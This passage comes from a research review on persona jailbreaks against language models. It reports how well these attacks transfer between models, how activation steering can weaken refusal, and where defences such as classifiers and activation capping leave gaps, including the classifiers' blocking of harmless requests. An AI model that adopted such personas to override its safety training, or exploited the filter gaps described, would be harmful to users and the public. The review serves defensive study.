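where dᵢ is the difference between persona i's ranks on the two models and n is the number of personas. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across four models from three families, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The average success rate was 17% on Llama 3.1 8B, 25% on Qwen3.5 9B, 29% on Qwen3.5 27B and 32% on Gemma 3 27B. The rankings therefore agreed better than the rates did, although one of the six comparisons was between the two sizes of Qwen.

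Li and colleagues also produced the personas without any description, by steering each model along the directions in its activations that corresponded to high or low levels of a trait. Here are the success rates for some of the personas, with their ranks among the 25 for system prompts:

| Persona | Llama, system prompt | Gemma, system prompt | Llama, steering | Gemma, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
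| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% (1st) | 42.0% (joint 8th) | 29.5% | 9.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% (joint 4th) | 23.0% (14th) | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| Psychopathy | 27.6% (6th) | 53.3% (1st) | 66.7% | 10.5% |
| Chaotic risk-taker | 18.4% (11th) | 52.5% (2nd) | 69.3% | 10.3% |
| Conscientious cooperator | 3.7% (23rd) | 12.3% (23rd) | 81.8% | 11.5% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% (25th) | 7.0% (25th) | 72.3% | 11.5% |

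The system-prompt rankings for Llama and Gemma are most similar for the safe personas, with the same three coming last in the same order. They differ more among the dangerous personas, and only the combined Dark Triad persona is in the top five on both models. The correlation between the two models is about 0.7, at the bottom of the reported range. Someone who tried Llama's most dangerous persona on Gemma would do better than Gemma's 32% average, but would miss several personas that succeed more than half the time. A ranking from one model can help in choosing which personas to test on another, but the second model still needs to be tested.

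Steering a model toward a persona gave very different results from describing the persona to it. On Llama, the conscientious cooperator was one of the safest personas when described but the most dangerous when steered. On Gemma, every steered persona had a success rate between 9.5% and 11.7%, so there was hardly a ranking to carry over. Li and colleagues found that the direction for conscientiousness in Llama pointed away from refusal, so steering along it could weaken refusal, even though you would expect a conscientious person to follow rules.

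This resembles the contrast Gupta and colleagues draw between text and internal representations, but Li and colleagues computed new directions for each model instead of copying them from one model to another. The relationships among the trait directions were nearly the same in all four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, while average success under steering ranged from 3.5% to 61.8%. Models can organise personality in a similar way and still differ greatly in how it affects refusal. Part of that difference may be technical, since steering of the same numerical strength could have a relatively weaker effect in a model with larger activations.

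The researchers also tried ten of the personas on two models that reason at length before answering. They reported success rates of 15.2% for QwQ-32B and 17.9% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Those rates average two ways of prompting, one of which added sample conversations on harmless subjects. On Llama, such samples reduced harmful answers even without a persona. With only a persona description in the system prompt, the rates were 23.3% and 21.5%, within the range for the other models. The persona rankings on the reasoning models also correlated positively with the earlier rankings.

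These personas are descriptions of temperament, and Li and colleagues tested them in single exchanges on open-weight models. Their results don't show whether a villain with a full biography, a character built up over ten turns, or DAN would keep its rank from one company's model to another's.

### What this would mean for commercial models

If shared representations are the main reason attacks carry over, a jailbreak that is strong on an open-weight model should be more likely to work on commercial models that represent language similarly. Persona-style attacks should carry over between companies more often than ciphers, after allowing for how well each works in general. Training a model to imitate a commercial chatbot's harmless answers should also make attacks developed on that model more likely to work on the chatbot. Angell and colleagues think that models may be converging on similar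 representations as they improve, in which case transfer should become easier unless defences improve too.

Outsiders can't check the first of these predictions directly, because the similarity measure requires activations that companies keep private. The evidence available to them is mixed. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that attacks on open models do not consistently work on proprietary ones. Wu and colleagues' tuned prompts sometimes carried over from Qwen to commercial models, but the famous personas failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The shared-representation account can explain those failures only by adding that a company can train its model to refuse particular prompts, even if the model is otherwise similar to others.

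Other explanations would predict many of the same results. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, as Llama's imitation of Sydney suggests. A villain's description could have similar effects on two models because both have learned the same stock character, even if their representations differ in most other ways. Some models also learn from other models' output, through distillation. Angell suggested that shared data and distillation explain why models in the same family score as more similar. Both could also make attacks transfer more often, so similarity and transfer could rise together without one causing the other.

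Safety training may be similar too. If two companies teach refusal mainly with blunt requests, their models may be weak against the same indirect ones. This would explain why a persona works on both models, and why it stops working on one after that company adds examples of personas to its training.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving copies of one base model different refusal training and measuring how well personas carry over between them. They could then repeat the test with base models that had learned from different text but received the same refusal training. Transfer should stay high among the copies if it depends mostly on shared representations or shared text, and should be higher among the models with the same refusal training if it depends mostly on safety training.

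## What protects deployed chatbots, and at what cost?

### Protective instructions

Developers can also use personas to defend a chatbot. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave small open-weight models a "Safety Monitor" persona. This raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak attempts, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The shortest description of the persona raised it by only half as much.

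Those figures seem to come from Qwen2.5 7B, and the effect varied a lot between models. With a matching protective persona, refusals rose from 19.0% to 29.1% on Llama 3.1 8B and stayed at 68.4% on Mistral 7B. Two models that were trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output refused nothing, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues think this further training had destroyed the models' safety training, so the persona had nothing to strengthen.

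Expert personas also made the models less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. These losses are for expert personas in general, but if the Safety Monitor behaves like the others, the version that protects best also loses the most accuracy. The safety results cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the Safety Monitor also refused harmless requests.

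Hu and colleagues designed a method called PRISM to avoid the loss of accuracy. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona and judges which answer is better. The researchers then train a small add-on to imitate the answers that the persona improved, along with a gate that activates the add-on only for questions where it is likely to help. On Qwen, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised JailbreakBench refusals from 55.7% to 62.0%, less than half the gain from the persona alone. It didn't change Llama's refusal rate on JailbreakBench.

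Zhang and colleagues tried three defences against the personas that their program had bred to suppress refusals. The first was a reminder in the system prompt that the model knows right from wrong and won't easily adopt a bad persona. For the second, GPT-4o reworded the persona before the target model read it. The third was an existing prompt template that tells a model to put safety first. These are the refusal rates on the AdvBench requests:

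| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Persona and reminder | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| Reworded persona | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Persona and safety-first template | 18.5% | 16.2% |

None of the defences restored even half of the refusals. The test was hard because the hostile persona was in the system prompt. It is also unclear how much harm the defences prevented, since these personas rarely produced harmful answers on their own.

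Operators also use system prompts to correct particular faults. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai. Such a fix is quick, but it doesn't apply to other products that use the same model with a different prompt.

### Activation capping

A developer who controls the model can also intervene in its activations. *The Assistant Axis* proposes activation capping, which keeps activations from falling below a set level along the direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. At each chosen layer, the software computes

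h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the activations score 4 along the axis, the minimum is −6, so the software adds six units of v and the score becomes 10. A score of 12 stays as it is.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 earlier responses. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. The cap reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, although Anthropic gives the reduction as "roughly 50%" in its summary. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

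Even a 60% reduction leaves 40% of the successful attacks working. The researchers also used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the true reduction may be slightly smaller.

They didn't measure how capping affects fiction. Pushing a model towards the Assistant makes it more resistant to role-play in general, and capping may have some of the same effect. In one replayed conversation, though, the capped Qwen agreed to play the insider-trading broker, then refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping may therefore still let a model play a character while changing what the character will do.

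No commercial chatbot is publicly known to use activation capping. *The Assistant Axis* describes using it in production as an open challenge, and Anthropic has released it only as a research demonstration. Some commercial systems monitor activations without changing them. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to continue.

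### Filters around the model

An external filter may stop a harmful answer even when a persona has completely overcome the model's own training. The filter does not play the chatbot's character, so it has no role to stay consistent with, and the dangerous steps in an answer are the same whichever persona gives them.

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse requests wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers added translations, rewordings and known styles of jailbreak, then trained two classifiers on the results. One checks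 the user's input, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

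Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of its training, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. However, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty participant found one jailbreak that worked across many questions.

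Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filters much cheaper. They first replaced the input classifier and the output classifier with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Next they added a smaller classifier that screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final design, a probe does the screening using activations that the chatbot has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the final score combines the two:

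score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
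| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the final design's breach rate is based on one breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, we would expect three or four, so the final design is probably more secure, but chance could explain the difference. Experts outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks against the third design that worked across questions, though this took automated tools and a great deal of effort.

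The 0.05% refusal rate, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the original design, which makes the improvement look much smaller. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be below 0.05%.

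Attacks that get past a filter may produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had beaten the first design. On a hard science test, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two suggests that an attacker might find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Neither study gives separate results for personas, though Sharma and colleagues name DAN as an example of what they want to stop. The probe isn't fully independent of the persona, because it reads the activations of the model playing it. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakened the harm signal at the start of the answer, though most of the signal was still present at the request. The external classifier gives some protection against this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that its errors overlapped less with the probe's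 than with another external classifier's.

### What the filters leave uncovered

Anthropic's published tests of constitutional classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most harmful things a persona might say are unrelated to these weapons. In the 2023 test by Shah and colleagues, personas were most effective at producing xenophobic propaganda and disinformation, which a weapons filter isn't designed to catch.

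Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has separate cybersecurity classifiers meant to block requests for ransomware, spyware and attacks on power or water systems. They don't cover general financial crimes, or fraud and scams that don't involve malware, though other classifiers cover some of what they leave out. Any subject-based filter would also have difficulty recognising a companion character that gradually cuts a lonely user off from friends, since no single message need mention a forbidden subject. Protection against harms like these depends much more on the model's own training.

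Broader filters would block more harmless requests. Anthropic already accepts some of this overblocking in cybersecurity, where its classifiers block a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the classifiers block a large share of low-risk requests, such as those to look for software flaws that other tools can already find.

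When the filters flag a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, says more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch, so nearly one in 20 could still have one. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for single requests, because a session can contain many requests and the user still gets an answer after a switch. Anthropic reports that the filters on the later Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

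### Screening requests with small draft models

Checking only the user's request is quick, but it can miss attacks whose danger becomes obvious only in the answer. Checking the answer as well means waiting for a large model to write it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues proposed having a very small model answer first (*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, May 2026). If jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones, the small model's answers should reveal the attack before the request reaches the large one.

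In their main tests, the small model wrote 20 draft answers to each request, and an existing safety classifier labelled every draft. The system blocked the request if

(1/b) × Σ ℓᵢ > τ

where b is the number of drafts, ℓᵢ is 1 if draft i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and τ is the threshold. With 20 drafts and a threshold of 0.15, four unsafe drafts were enough. A refusal by the small model also counted as a warning. Nobody sees the drafts, so it doesn't matter if they are badly written.

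This means a jailbreak doesn't have to transfer reliably for the defence to work. Cai and colleagues found that harmless requests almost never led to unsafe drafts, while many jailbreaks led to at least a few. One of their draft models had 125 million parameters, and the largest models it protected had 70 billion or more.

Having the classifier read the drafts instead of only the request reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4%. For two kinds of automated attack, the reduction was 57% for optimised suffixes and 7.7% for prompts that a program evolves from existing jailbreaks. Compared with reading the large model's full answer, reading the drafts reduced missed attacks by an average of 17.4%, but the standard deviation was 44.7%, so the drafts probably did worse in some cases. With the drafts, the classifier detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer could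 take more than five minutes.

The system wrongly blocked about one in 50 harmless requests, the same as the classifier alone, but those requests were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks. Cai and colleagues didn't test personas as a separate type of attack. A tiny model might not follow a long character description well enough to reveal the danger. It might also write something alarming in response to an innocent horror story, which would increase false alarms. The three large models were all open-weight and from 2024, so it is uncertain how well the method would detect attacks written for today's leading chatbots.

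### Fiction, role-play and companions

Users who want a story and users who want help making a weapon often make the same request for a chatbot to play a character. A novelist may need a convincing poisoner, and a customer of a companion app pays for a consistent character. A defence triggered by the character will interfere with these uses, while one triggered by dangerous content mostly won't. The Safety Monitor persona and activation capping are closer to the first kind, and the constitutional classifiers are closer to the second. Even a content filter could interrupt a thriller about a biological attack if the author wanted realistic laboratory scenes.

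The published measurements provide little evidence about how defences affect villain role-play. Hu and colleagues checked exam accuracy, Cai and colleagues used everyday questions, and the 0.05% refusal rate covers all kinds of traffic. A defence could do well on all three measures and still make villains break character, as Liao and colleagues' Freddy Krueger did.

OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to play characters that users request as long as it stays within the root rules, so a villain may threaten a detective but can't give the reader working instructions for a nerve agent. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sorts requests by activity, such as writing malware or fixing code, and has no separate category for fiction. A request for working ransomware would presumably be prohibited even if the code were presented as the work of a character in a novel.

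Developers have also changed how they train models to refuse. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI explained that training a model to either help fully or refuse outright works badly when the user's intention is unclear. It now uses "safe-completions", which train the model to give as much help as it safely can. This works better for fiction, because a poisoner character can stay in the scene and keep talking while the text leaves out the dose. It may also help against persona attacks, since these often use the persona to obscure what the user wants.

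OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses unnecessarily less often. It gives no rates for either improvement and no results for role-play. It also describes more consistent limits for users under 18, so a teenager and an adult who ask for the same character may get different replies.

### How safeguards can distort a transfer test

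If jailbreaks developed on an unguarded chatbot rarely work on a competitor's product, the two models may have different weaknesses, but a filter on the second product could produce the same result even if the models were identical. In Anthropic's 2025 test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Treating the unguarded system as the source and the guarded one as the target would give a transfer ratio of about 0.05, although the underlying model was the same.

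Measured transfer between two products would also depend on the subjects tested. If the filter covers weapons but not propaganda, a persona might fail on every weapons question yet succeed on propaganda. It would then appear to transfer poorly in a test made up mostly of weapons questions and well in one made up mostly of propaganda.

With Fable 5, a flagged persona prompt goes to Opus 4.8, so either a refusal or a harmful answer could come from Opus. A tester who wants to measure Fable 5 would have to record which model wrote each reply.

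Two people can also get different results from the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account might well be flagged, and would then get more refusals than an attacker trying the same persona from a new account.

OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protection against them and tests them again. For GPT-5.6, it also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks automatically. A well-known persona may therefore fail on the newest model because the company has already patched it, and such a failure is weak evidence of whether a new persona would transfer.

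Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by testing the bare model and the finished product separately, where the developer allows it. On a closed product, they can at least record whether the model refused in its own words, a filter displayed a notice, or the refusal came after part of an answer had appeared, as happened on DeepSeek's website. In that last case, the persona had worked on the model, but the product cut off the answer.
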